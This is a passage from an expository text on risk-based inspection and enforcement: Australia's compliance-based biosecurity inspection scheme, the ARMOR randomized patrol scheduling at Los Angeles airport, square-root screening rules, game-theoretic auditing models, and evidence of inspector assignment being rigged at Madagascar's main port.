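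Suppose that treating a contaminated consignment costs another $800, and that an extra $75 of cleaning cuts the chance of contamination from 10% to 1%. A failure at the lower rate also means ten inspections where the importer would otherwise have expected 2.5, which adds $1,875. Cleaning a consignment then saves

0.25 × 0.09 × ($800 + $1,875) = $60

on average, less than the $75 it costs. The same importer would clean carefully under full inspection, where every contaminated consignment leads to a failure. Other settings give different results:

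| Passes needed (*i*) | Lower rate (*f*) | Average saving from cleaning at the lower rate | Worth $75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | $27 | No |
| 10 | 0.25 | $60 | No |
| 14 | 0.25 | $77 | Barely |
| 10 | 0.50 | $92 | Yes |

A very low inspection rate is a generous reward, but an importer who has earned it is unlikely to lose it by being careless. At *f* = 0.5 the reward is smaller and the importer has more reason to protect it. (These figures ignore any later failures, which would raise the savings slightly.)

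### The inspection game

Rossiter and Hester, in *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives* (2017), model this problem as a game between an authority and one importer. The authority commits to a rule, and the importer then decides how much to invest in lasting improvements, such as better processing equipment, and how much care to take with each consignment. The simulation covers 100 consignments a year for 20 years.

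They compared the basic rule with two more lenient versions. Under CSP-3, the version Australia mostly used at the time, officers inspect the next four consignments after a failure. If all four pass, the importer returns to the lower rate, and goes back to full inspection only if another consignment fails before *i* more have passed. An isolated failure therefore leads to three extra inspections when *f* is 0.25, compared with 7.5 under the basic rule.

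When *f* was low, the simulated importer took great care under full inspection and often none once the inspection rate dropped. When *f* was high, the importer sent cleaner goods, even at the lower rate, than it would have if officers had always inspected everything. This is because an importer who is inspected every time can't earn fewer inspections by being careful.

The best rule for the authority changed with the assumptions about costs:

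| Assumption | Best option for the authority |
|---|---|
| Main case | Basic rule, *i* = 14, *f* = 0.5 |
| Contaminated goods cost the importer more to treat | The same, about 25% better than inspecting everything |
| Lasting improvements cost a quarter as much | CSP-3, *i* = 14, *f* = 0.3 |
| Inspectors miss 20% of contamination instead of 5% | Basic rule, *i* = 14, *f* = 0.4 |
| Inspections cost the authority four times as much | Basic rule, *i* = 14, *f* = 0.2 |
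| Inspections cost the importer a third as much | Inspect everything |
| Care with each consignment is less effective | Inspect everything |
| A missed pest costs 60 times as much as an inspection | Inspect everything |

The costs behind these settings are illustrative, so the settings are not recommendations for particular goods. In the main case, one inspection costs the importer 30% of the return on a consignment. Rossiter and Hester also tried no *i* above 14 and no *f* above 0.5, so a stricter rule might have done better. More generally, history-based inspection works best when importers find inspections or failures expensive and can reduce contamination through improvements they can't switch off once they have earned the lower inspection rate.

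Importers also differ in how much compliance costs them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*, describe an earlier theory by Harrington in which firms also move between two inspection groups according to their record. In this theory, firms with low compliance costs always comply and firms with high costs never do, so the rule changes the behaviour only of firms in between, which alternate between complying and not complying.

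### What participants did when they understood the rule

The Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis at the University of Melbourne tested such rules in a laboratory before the government tried them on importers. Participants played importers choosing between suppliers, some of whom were more likely to send contaminated goods. The researchers varied the inspection rule, how much they told participants about it, the feedback they gave, and the costs of an inspection or of failing one. Some participants could also choose which rule applied to them.

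Rossiter and colleagues report that participants chose similar suppliers under the basic rule and CSP-3, but those who understood their rule better tended to choose safer suppliers. Feedback on past inspections also helped, most of all when it showed how much participants had saved by avoiding inspections. Letting people choose between rules with different settings could backfire if the lighter one had no qualifying conditions.

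Such information helped in this experiment, although tax offices fear that taxpayers would misuse it. It probably helped because the rule offered a reward that participants could earn only by passing inspections, and they had to understand the rule to know that safer suppliers were worth paying for. But participants could respond only by changing supplier, not by hiding anything from an inspector, splitting a shipment or starting again under another name. The experiment therefore supports explaining the rule to ordinary importers, but it doesn't show how a smuggler would use the explanation.

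Importers can also misunderstand a simple rule. Rossiter and colleagues warn that people told they have a one-in-five chance of inspection may think officers will inspect every fifth consignment. An importer who believes that will feel safe just after an inspection, like the laboratory taxpayers in Vienna who expected a break after an audit.

### A trial with real importers

From August 2016 to December 2017, Australia's agriculture department tried the basic rule on peat and certain vegetable seeds, with *i* = 10 and *f* = 0.25. It had previously inspected all of these goods. Every importer of eligible goods could take part, so there was no control group. Rossiter and colleagues therefore compared import records from before and during the trial, and interviewed importers and customs brokers in two rounds.

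The researchers found little sign that anyone had changed their behaviour, for better or worse. This is weak evidence about the rule, because hardly anyone received the reward of fewer inspections. Eight seed importers avoided a total of 67 inspections. One large importer brought in more than 300 clean lines (types of goods within a consignment) in a row and could have expected to skip between 240 and 270 inspections, but skipped one. Brokers had to enter a special code by hand, some officers had trouble using the software that flagged whether to inspect, and news of the trial didn't always reach the staff who were supposed to apply it.

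The department had also limited the risk by choosing products that were already clean, which left little room for improvement. And importers had no reason to replace a supplier for a temporary trial.

Import records alone could easily have misled the researchers. According to the records, one large seed importer stopped buying from six countries during the trial and started buying from another, but the importer said nothing had changed. Brokers sometimes enter the last port of departure as the country of origin, which may explain the discrepancy.

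The clearest improvement was in the paperwork. The department sent seed importers reports showing which of their suppliers' goods had failed inspection, and some importers noticed that their brokers had been entering the wrong supplier or type of seed. Afterwards, staff saw more specific descriptions of the goods. One importer, who had two suppliers that kept sending contaminated seed with clean test reports, said it would use the department's reports to decide which companies to keep buying from.

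### What the scheme covers now

The scheme has grown considerably since the trial. In November 2016 it covered 21 categories of plant products. The Department of Agriculture's web page for importers, *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, last updated in June 2025, lists 60 plant entries, including dried fruit, nuts, spices, peat and many kinds of fresh produce, but not vegetable seeds. The scheme also covers some animal products, such as prawns, feathers and hides. For tea bags and some medicines, the rule sets how often officers check the documents, not the goods.

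More products have joined the scheme since then. Frozen fruit and vegetables were due to join in August 2025 (Department of Agriculture [DAFF], 2025), and processed nuts followed in December. The department added fresh garlic, bulgur wheat and Indian pomegranate seeds from 26 August 2026 (DAFF, *New plant commodities incorporated onto the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, 2026).

The department sets *i* and *f* separately for each product and reviews them regularly. In 2019 only durians and saffron used the basic rule, while the other plant products used CSP-3. According to the 2025 page, an importer who fails returns to 100% inspection. This fits the basic rule, but the description may be simplified.

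### Shell firms and smugglers

A new importer has no record to count in its favour, so it starts under full inspection. Closing a company after a failure and opening another therefore brings no immediate advantage, unlike in Delhi, where a new firm had no record to count against it.

But a smuggler can build a good record and then start sending false consignments. The evader in the earlier example gains 10,000 from each false consignment that gets through and loses 20,000 if caught. After ten clean consignments, the inspection rate falls to 25%. On average, three false consignments then get through before officers catch one, which leaves a profit of 10,000. Inspections of the ten clean consignments, at $250 each, reduce this to 7,500.

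Raising *f* to 0.5 would turn that profit into a loss, because on average only one consignment would get through for each one caught. The increase might not stop a shell company that never pays the penalty. If the company loses only goods worth 5,000 when officers catch it, it still makes 2,500 per attempt on average, and its owner can do it again under another name. An established seed company has much more to lose, since it may import hundreds of lines a year and would face many extra inspections after repeated failures.

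Attaching the record to the overseas supplier makes it harder for an importer to escape a bad one. The department has done this for American cherries and stone fruit, so a new Australian importer of a supplier's fruit would inherit that supplier's record, good or bad.

Rossiter and colleagues mention that importers might time their consignments to take advantage of the lower inspection rate. Because the scheme counts lines, a trader could presumably also split clean goods into many small lines, pass ten inspections quickly, and hold the doubtful cargo until the lower rate applies. The Philippine importers split their shipments to avoid inspection, but here the purpose would be to pass more inspections.

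A skilled smuggler wouldn't need to send clean goods first. If someone hides contraband in every consignment and officers find it in one inspection in twenty, the smuggler's record looks the same as that of an honest importer with a 5% failure rate. Under the rule, officers would inspect 36% of each importer's consignments and catch fewer than 2% of the smuggler's.

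## Random patrols and screening at American airports

Australian officers can set an importer's inspection rate based on its record, but airport police usually have no record of the person they most want to stop, who may come only once. In the late 2000s, Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) served 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and its police had too few officers and dogs to cover every road and terminal. The authorities had already arrested several people for plotting to attack the airport.

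Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that, before 2007, the airport police ran one vehicle checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it from road to road in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who watched for long enough could have predicted where the police would be. The sequence also did not account for which roads led to the most valuable targets. The police wanted a random schedule, so researchers at the University of Southern California built a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to produce one. The police began using it to schedule checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November.

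### How ARMOR draws up a schedule

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe four steps:

1. The police enter the number of checkpoints and the time slots, and the program lists every possible placement.
2. For each placement and each road an attacker might take, the program sets two values, one for how good the outcome is for the police and one for how good it is for the attacker. They depend on the traffic (a busy checkpoint catches fewer people), the damage an attack would do, and the kind of attacker.
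3. The program calculates how often to use each placement, on the assumption that attackers know these probabilities and respond in the way that suits them best, which may mean staying away.
4. It draws a placement at random with those probabilities. Officers can overrule the draw, but the program warns them if the change would undermine the schedule.

In the third step, the program maximizes

Σ P(t) × x(i) × R(t, i, j)

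over all placements *i* and kinds of attacker *t*. Here x(i) is the probability of a placement, P(t) is the chance of facing that kind of attacker, and R is the value of the outcome to the police. The road *j* is whichever one that attacker likes best given all the probabilities, so it can change whenever the program adjusts them. This makes the problem slow to solve. The largest version had 784 ways of placing dogs in eight terminals, and the police wanted to allow for at least four kinds of attacker. An older method treats every combination of the four attackers' choices as a separate case, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 cases. The method in ARMOR handles each kind of attacker separately and took less than 80 seconds.

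Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and only roads A and B lead to valuable targets. Pita and colleagues say the program might choose A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time. An attacker who knows these figures still can't tell which road will have no checkpoint tomorrow.

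### What commitment adds

Commitment means fixing an inspection policy in advance, so that evaders respond to the policy as a whole. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, an earlier paper by Pita, Jain and colleagues, shows the value of commitment with an abstract game in which the police choose A or B and the attacker chooses C or D.

| | Attacker chooses C | Attacker chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Police choose A | Police 2, attacker 1 | Police 4, attacker 0 |
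| Police choose B | Police 1, attacker 0 | Police 3, attacker 2 |

The police get one point more from A than from B, whatever the attacker does. If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker therefore expects A and chooses C, and the police get 2. If the police commit to B, the attacker chooses D and the police get 3. If they commit to tossing a coin between A and B, the attacker still chooses D, and the police average 3.5. The attacker switches to C once the probability of A passes two thirds, so the police can average almost 3.67 by keeping it just below that.

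The police gain by committing to patrols that they will sometimes regret, and a customs office faces the same difficulty. If its inspections deter everyone from misdeclaring shoes, officers who inspect shoes will find nothing, and a manager judged on results will want to move them elsewhere. Once importers expect that move, the inspections will no longer deter them.

### The best random policy in a small case

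Suppose an evader can misdeclare either a consignment of shoes, saving 10 in duty, or a consignment of toys, saving 6. An evader who is caught loses 10. One consignment of each kind arrives every day, and the office can inspect 0.6 consignments a day on average, so the two inspection rates must add up to 0.6.

By the formula for the deterrence threshold, the expected gain is 10 − 20p from shoes at an inspection rate of *p*, and 6 − 16(0.6 − p) from toys. If either gain is larger, the evader takes it, and the office can reduce it by moving some inspections there. The best it can do is to make the two equal:

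10 − 20p = 6 − 16(0.6 − p)

which gives p = 13.6/36, or about 0.38 for shoes and 0.22 for toys.

| Policy | Rate for shoes | Rate for toys | Gain from shoes | Gain from toys | Evader's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inspections on shoes | 0.60 | 0 | −2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Equal rates | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Equal gains | 0.378 | 0.222 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Inspecting only the riskier goods is the worst of these policies, because the evader switches to toys and is never inspected. Inspecting all goods at the same rate is better, but it wastes inspections on toys. The best policy uses a risk score to set the odds of inspection for each kind of declaration, then selects declarations at random according to those odds.

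The evader still has a net gain of 2.44. Deterring both kinds of evasion would require inspection rates of 0.5 and 0.375, for a total of 0.875 inspections a day.

When the gains are exactly equal, the evader might choose either, but the office would prefer that he choose toys, because it loses an average of 6.2 to successful evasion if he picks shoes and 4.7 if he picks toys. Rounding the rates to 0.38 and 0.22 happens to make toys slightly better for him, with a gain of 2.48 compared with 2.40 from shoes.

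The office also needs to know how much the evader would lose if caught. At these rates, a shell company that loses only 2 when caught would gain an average of 5.47 from shoes and 4.22 from toys. The best inspection rates against it are 0.44 for shoes and 0.16 for toys.

If the office also handles hats, on which an evader can save only 2 in duty, the best policy is never to inspect them, because the evader already gets 2.44 elsewhere. A few random inspections of hats would still be worth making as exploration, although nothing in this model justifies them.

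### From roads to passengers

The same researchers later built IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights and began a pilot in October 2009. They also built GUARDS for the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that screens American air passengers, to randomize a range of its airport activities.

Passenger screening is closer to a customs office's problem, because each passenger has a risk level, much as each declaration has a score. Brown, Sinha and colleagues modelled it as a threat screening game in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016). The screener groups passengers by risk level and flight, then decides how often to send each group through each combination of equipment, without exceeding the machines' capacity in the time available. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses a flight and a method of attack, but can't choose a risk level.

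Assuming that attackers can't change their risk level is reasonable if the level comes from years of travel history or a background check. It suits customs less well, since an importer can get a new risk level by registering a company or borrowing an established trader's name. A customs version would have to let evaders pay to move into another category and include the cost of entering each one.

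Another weakness of a profile that always picks out the same kind of passenger is that people can learn from repeated trips whether it picks them.

### Press's square-root rule

The American scientist William Press concluded that the best rule for airport screening is to screen people in proportion to the square root of their risk. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2010) in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, he explains that screening in direct proportion to risk finds a terrorist no faster than screening everyone equally, because officers keep stopping the same innocent high-risk travellers. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of a person nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist, who should face three times as many screenings.

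The derivation assumes that exactly one person in a population is a terrorist, and r is the probability that it is a particular person. If officers screen that person with probability q on each trip and keep no record of earlier screenings, the first screening takes 1/q trips on average. The average number of trips until the terrorist is screened is then Σ r/q, summed over everyone. The screening probabilities must add up to the number of people officers can screen. Within that limit, the average is lowest when moving a little screening from one person to another no longer helps. This happens when r/q² is the same for everybody, so q must be proportional to √r.

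In an example with ten people, one has a 50% chance of being the terrorist, and the other nine share the remaining 50% equally. Officers can screen one person at a time. Equal screening takes an average of 10 trips to find the terrorist, and so does screening in proportion to risk. The square-root rule screens the high-risk person a quarter of the time and each of the others one time in twelve, which lowers the average to 8 trips.

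In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Meng (2012) objects that this is the wrong goal for an airport. A suicide bomber makes only one trip that matters, so screeners should minimize the chance that he gets through on that trip. Meng also notes that Press's formula can produce screening probabilities above 1, and corrects it by screening the highest-risk people every time and dividing the remaining screenings among everyone else. In Meng's example, officers can screen 220 of 880 people. Forty people each have a 1% chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 0.25% chance, and the other 640 share the remaining 10%.

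| Rule | Chance of escaping on one trip | Average trips before a screening |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 75% | 4 |
| Square root | 33.75% | 2.2 |
| The 220 people with the highest risk | 15% | No average, because 15% of the time it never happens |

A smuggler who sends a container every month is closer to Press's terrorist than to Meng's, because catching him on the fifth trip is still worthwhile. But both Press and Meng treat each person's risk as fixed before screening starts. In the shoes and toys example, the evader decides after seeing the inspection rates, so nobody can say in advance how likely either declaration is to be false. The rates depend on what he could gain and lose. Applying a square root to last year's fraud rates would therefore solve a different problem, and so would Meng's rule of inspecting only the highest scores, which an evader could escape by moving to a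 lower one.

### When it is better to concentrate

The equal-gains policy is best because the evader can switch from shoes to toys. Suppose instead that one importer can bring in only shoes and another only toys, and both would evade if evasion were profitable.

| Policy | Shoe importer | Toy importer | Average duty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.378 and 0.222 | Evades | Evades | 10.9 |
| Rates of 0.50 and 0.10, announced | Deterred | Evades | 5.4 |

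(The rate for shoes has to be very slightly above 0.50.) Giving up on toys halves the loss. Against the single evader who can switch, the loss would be 5.4 under the announced policy and 4.7 under the equal-gains policy. The best choice depends on how easily evaders can switch, which cannot be inferred from the inspection budget and the penalties.

Edward Lazear made the general argument for announcing concentrated enforcement in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). If there are too few police to deter speeding on every road and their positions are secret, drivers speed everywhere because the average risk of a fine is small. If the police announce their positions, drivers at least slow down in those places. Secrecy works better when there are enough police for the average risk to deter speeding, because announcing their positions would then tell drivers where it is safe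 to speed.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that concentrating enforcement can deter more speeding than spreading it evenly, even when every road and every day is alike. Suppose a fifth of drivers slow down if they have at least a 2% chance of being stopped, and the rest slow down only if the chance is at least 30%. The police have enough officers for an average chance of 10%. If they keep it at 10% every day, they deter a fifth of drivers. If they raise it to 30% on two days a week and lower it to 2% on the other five, the average is still 10%, but they deter everyone on two days and a fifth of drivers on the others, or 43% overall. They can pick the two days at random, as long as drivers know when a crackdown is on. Eeckhout and colleagues found support for the theory in speeding data from the Belgian police.

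Crackdowns of this kind work when raising the inspection rate from low to moderate deters few people but raising it further deters many. They also work only if people can't wait for them to end. A commuter has to drive today, but an importer can often hold a container for a week or send it to another port, as happened when British officers announced checks at Felixstowe. A crackdown would therefore work better on goods that spoil quickly than on clothes.

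### Two models of auditing from 2026

The shoes and toys case has one evader, and the office knows everything about him. Two papers from 2026 work out what happens when there are many people, audits are costly and the office has incomplete knowledge.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an office that pays out benefits or tax relief. People know what they are entitled to and can claim a higher category. The office commits to an audit rate for each category of claim, and an audit always reveals the truth. If several patterns of claiming would be stable under those rates, Das and colleagues assume the office gets the one that is worst for it.

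They find that the office can get as close as it likes to the best result by making false claims in the audited categories almost equally attractive. If the office lets a liar gain *u*, the rate for each category is

(payment − u) / total loss if caught

and this is the same calculation as for the shoes and toys. Suppose the categories pay $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, everyone is entitled to at least $1,000, and anyone caught repays the claim and a further $1,500. To make lying pointless, the office never audits the lowest claims, and audits slightly more than 1,000/3,500 = 29% of the middle ones and 2,000/4,500 = 44% of the highest. It can also choose lower rates and tolerate some lying, if audits are expensive. The algorithm compares these options quickly even when there are many categories.

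In one of the paper's examples, people with low entitlements are indifferent between lying and telling the truth at an audit rate of exactly 25%. If they all lie at that rate, the office's net result is 0.25. At a rate just above 25%, they all tell the truth and the result is almost 1.88. A sensible office would therefore set the rate slightly above 25%, although there is no best rate in this example because the office could always do better by moving a little closer to 25%.

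Das and colleagues also prove that the office gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. This holds if penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments, if no single claimant is big enough to affect the totals, and if the office knows how entitlements are distributed. But in the example with three categories, if the office has a fixed number of audits and can cover no more than 1,000/4,500 = 22% of claimants, everyone claiming $3,000 is a stable outcome whatever rule it chooses.

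That prediction is too pessimistic for a real tax office, because the model includes no taxpayers who are honest on principle. In Norway, auditors corrected the returns of only a fifth of a group selected for claiming large deductions. Das and colleagues take the score as given and leave the study of mistaken audits to future work.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the institution design its score and its audits together. A person who falls short of the pass mark can improve honestly or fake one of the entries, and the institution chooses how often to check each entry. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential, inflate their income or invent assets, at costs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than succeeding. If the lender checks both entries 5% of the time, inventing assets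 has the lowest expected cost, 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant does that. At 40%, faking either entry has an expected cost of at least 1, so the applicant earns the credential.

The lender doesn't need to go as high as 40%, because checking assets 20% of the time and income 15% of the time is enough to leave the applicant no better off lying. But if it checks only assets, the applicant inflates their income instead. This is displacement within a single form, as when Ecuadorian firms responded to a letter about revenue by reporting higher costs.

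Displacement also makes the best allocation of checks hard to compute. If one person can fake entries A and B, and another can fake B and C, each is deterred only when the institution checks both of their entries often enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation of a fixed number of checks across many entries is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An inspectorate with a fixed staff faces this version of the problem. The problem becomes manageable if the institution can instead buy as many checks as it wants at a set price, and wants only to maximize the value of deterrence minus this cost.

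Their most useful result for tax and customs is that an institution can keep an informative entry in its score even if people can fake it, as long as it checks the entry often enough to make faking unprofitable. They also show that when audits sometimes accuse honest people, accuracy peaks at the audit rate just high enough to deter faking, provided that deterrence is worth the false accusations. Beyond that rate, more audits only hurt honest applicants, who eventually stop applying.

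The two papers differ on penalties because only one allows for wrongful accusations. In the model by Das and colleagues, a higher penalty never makes the office worse off, since it never falls on honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that a 10% chance of losing 4 deters a faker as well as a 40% chance of losing 1, but does more harm to an honest person whom the auditor wrongly accuses. An institution that ignores this harm will choose few audits and severe penalties, while a regulator who counts it will prefer more audits and milder penalties.

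Both papers also analyse how an institution could learn the best rates by trial and error. In the model by Das and colleagues, halving the average shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that it can take eight times as many when the gains from faking come in distinct lumps. But both papers assume that the institution sees its true result after each round, including losses from lies it didn't catch or the benefit of deterring someone. A customs office can't see those losses, because of the selective labels problem, or that benefit, because a deterred importer looks the same as one who was always honest.

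Both papers assume that people know the audit rates. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hiding the rates would generally deter people less than publishing them, because people would believe the rates to be no higher than they are. Italian taxpayers, however, seem to have believed that the rates were higher than they were. Neither paper tests its model on real claims or declarations.

### What the evaluations of ARMOR measured

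Researchers have tested ARMOR in more ways than most systems of its kind, but most of the tests concern the quality of its schedules. Pita and colleagues calculated the police's expected score under ARMOR's schedule and under one that gave every terminal the same chance of a dog patrol. For one Friday, six dog units scored −1.47 on the equal-chance schedule, while on ARMOR's schedule three units scored 1.37 and six scored 4.50.

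These scores use the same values for attacks and arrests that ARMOR uses to choose its schedule, so ARMOR could not have scored lower. The values are police experts' estimates. If they are right, the comparison still shows that weighting the odds can matter more than doubling the number of dogs. Taylor and colleagues found that quadrupling the loss to the police from a successful attack barely changed the schedule, but they warn that other errors in the values could change it greatly.

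They also describe laboratory experiments in which people played a game of stealing treasure that pirates guarded on different schedules. In every version, ARMOR's schedules did better than schedules that gave each location an equal chance of being guarded, whether participants knew the guards' probabilities or knew nothing about them. This is useful because ARMOR assumes that attackers know the probabilities exactly, and real attackers would not. In one week at LAX, for instance, the police never used one of five checkpoints during a particular shift, but the following week they used it for 14% of placements. Still, people playing for small sums in a laboratory may not plan as terrorists do.

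The field evidence consists mainly of arrests and opinions. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR, including 22 guns in one car. Taylor and colleagues say these stops led to five arrests, although their own list shows no arrests for three of the seven. They take the finds as an encouraging sign that the checkpoints catch potential attackers at a high rate. That rate can't be calculated from the finds, because nobody knows how many armed people drove through or took another road, and carrying a gun to an airport doesn't prove an intention to attack it. Comparing the finds with those from earlier years would not isolate the effect of ARMOR's scheduling, since by 2009 the police also had a larger budget and ran several checkpoints at once instead of one.

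Police chiefs praised the system, and outside security experts from Israel called it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers hardly ever overruled its schedules, perhaps because they trusted them or perhaps just because accepting them was easier. All this is good evidence that ARMOR was practical, and its schedules were clearly less predictable than the repeating sequence they replaced, but none of this shows that anyone abandoned an attack.

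Measuring deterrence at an airport may be impossible. Attacks are so rare that years without one are weak evidence of deterrence, and Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical and possibly unethical to switch the system off on some days as a test. They also count it as a success for LAX if an attacker chooses a different target. A national customs service can't count it as a success when evaders move to another port, because it is responsible for that port too.

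Customs and tax offices are better placed to run the missing experiment. False declarations are common, and missing a few more of them for a month would do limited harm. An office could give randomly chosen groups of importers different inspection rates, tell them the rates, and compare the total duty they pay across all ports and products. It would also have to make sure the draw stayed random in practice, since insiders at a port in Madagascar stopped one from being random.

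## Random assignment of customs inspectors in Madagascar

Inspectors at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, were supposed to receive customs declarations at random. Customs brokers, who file declarations for importers, gain little from bribing one inspector if they can't tell who will get their next declaration. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) uses the customs service's records to show that insiders were steering some brokers' declarations to chosen inspectors.

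### How a declaration reaches an inspector

The port had about 16 inspectors at a time. Each oversaw about $17 million in tax a year, or 1.3% of all the tax Madagascar collected. Inspectors earned a salary of roughly $11,000, which is 21 times the country's GDP per person, plus a share of the fines they issued. But in a 2017 survey of inspectors, only 6% said that unethical conduct was punished.

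A declaration went through five steps:

1. The broker registered it in ASYCUDA, customs software that more than 100 countries use.
2. GasyNet, an outside company that helps the customs service with risk analysis, gave it a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommended a check of either the documents or the goods.
3. The software assigned it to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest declarations waiting. The port manager could override this choice.
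4. The inspector decided whether to follow the recommendation, whether to correct the declared value and whether to record fraud.
5. The importer or broker paid, and customs released the goods.

The third step isn't strictly random, since it depends on queue length and faster inspectors get more declarations. But brokers can't normally predict whose queue will be shortest, so an inspector who handles 8% of all declarations should handle about 8% of each broker's.

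### Pairs that meet too often

The test compares those two percentages:

excess share = inspector's share of one broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

Suppose the broker files 200 declarations in half a year. The inspector should get about 16 of them.

| Declarations the inspector gets | Excess share | Probability of getting at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 points | 54% |
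| 22 | 3 points | 8% |
| 26 | 5 points | 1% |
| 38 | 11 points | About 1 in 2 million |

Chalendard and colleagues called a pair suspicious if chance would produce a number that high no more than 1% of the time, which in this example means 26 or more. They also allowed for uncertainty about how fast each inspector worked. With about 690 pairs every half-year, a 1% test could flag up to seven by chance. They found 23 on average, so some may be false alarms, but chance can't explain most of them. Suspicious pairs accounted for 10.3% of the 45,058 declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

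The researchers could not check whether a particular declaration had gone to the shortest queue, because the software kept no record of which inspectors were logged in at a given moment. They therefore had to use this indirect method, which counts all of a suspicious pair's declarations, including those that reached the inspector without manipulation.

Most of the manipulation happened inside the software, before the port manager intervened. He reassigned only 6% of declarations, but his changes made the pattern worse. Nobody observed a bribe, but an outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year is normal, and that long queues formed outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to see clients.

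### What the chosen inspectors did

| | Suspicious pairs | Other declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average tax rate | 36% | 30% |
| GasyNet issued advice on the true value | 21% | 8% |
| Declared price, compared with the median for similar goods | About 15% lower | About 9% lower |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 13% | 8% |

The higher rate of recorded fraud in the suspicious pairs (last row) does not show that the inspectors were honest, because these declarations were riskier to begin with. Among similar declarations, and allowing for differences between inspectors and between brokers, a 10-point higher excess share was associated with a 2.8-point lower chance of recorded fraud. Inspectors also cleared the goods about 20% faster and made smaller corrections to the declared value.

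Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher, or about $2.3 million more every six months. This estimate depends heavily on how they measure the true price. A 10-point rise in the excess share goes with a 21% greater revenue loss when they use prices reported by exporting countries and weights measured at the port. It goes with a 3.9% greater loss when they use prices declared in Madagascar and control for more differences, which would imply a total loss of only about 0.5%. They have good reasons to prefer the larger figure, because importers also understate the prices declared in Madagascar and some of the extra controls could hide the effect of corruption. Neither figure includes bribes to inspectors who were randomly assigned a declaration.

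Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. The most corrupt inspectors still looked like good performers because they received the most valuable declarations. An inspector who collects $15,000 on a declaration that should yield $20,000 looks better than an inspector who collects the full $10,000 due on a smaller declaration.

### Innocent explanations

Some brokers and inspectors might work on the same days, so a second model accounted for the day of the week. It produced almost the same result, with 10.1% of declarations in suspicious pairs. The preferential treatment also remained when the researchers accounted for how often a pair had dealt with each other before, how busy the inspector was, or whether the broker had filed outside office hours.

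These inspectors were more lenient with particular brokers, which suggests that IT staff were not simply sending declarations to careless inspectors who knew nothing of the scheme. A careless inspector would be lax with every broker. Inspectors might also know some goods better than others, so the researchers compared how the same inspector treated the same product. Declared prices were still lower in the suspicious pairs and inspectors corrected them less, but the difference in lost revenue was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It was also indistinguishable from zero in a much smaller sample limited to large importers.

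The most persuasive test looks at imports where choosing an inspector would bring little benefit. Suspicious pairs handled none of the tax-exempt imports and only 1% of imports from trusted traders, whose goods inspectors don't check.

### Moving the draw outside customs

After seeing early results, the head of customs punished several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and gave GasyNet the job of assigning declarations. GasyNet began on 18 November 2017, and the suspicious pairs almost vanished.

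About four months later they returned, because IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of new declarations. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%, bypassed GasyNet's random assignment. GasyNet could identify them by comparing the declarations it had assigned each day with those that cleared customs.

This episode provides the study's best evidence. Even in a fair draw, some brokers and inspectors are paired more often than average by chance. Among the declarations that GasyNet assigned, these chance pairings were not associated with higher risk, faster clearance or less recorded fraud. Those associations reappeared only among the withheld declarations, which had an average tax rate of 38%, compared with 29% for the rest, and declared prices about 21% below the median, compared with 5% below for the rest. Not all the withheld declarations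 were corrupt. Switching off the message affected everyone who filed at that moment, and only 36% of the withheld declarations belonged to suspicious pairs.

Tax per declaration rose in the first months of the new system, but the gain didn't last. Chalendard and colleagues put the loss over the whole year at 2.6% of revenue, not much less than before. They say that better IT eventually ended the manipulation. However, the World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* reports that after a new president took office in 2019, the government replaced the head of customs, kept key IT staff and weakened the penalties for inspectors.

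The same case study credits a wider set of reforms with doubling customs revenue in four years. The reforms included performance contracts for inspectors, and customs transferred 6 of the port's 15 inspectors. But the doubling is in local currency, and customs revenue rose from 4.9% of GDP in 2014 to 5.7% in 2017. The case study doesn't separate the effect of the reforms from other causes. Some inspectors also gamed the contracts' performance indicators, so customs had to change the indicators.

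### When the labels are false

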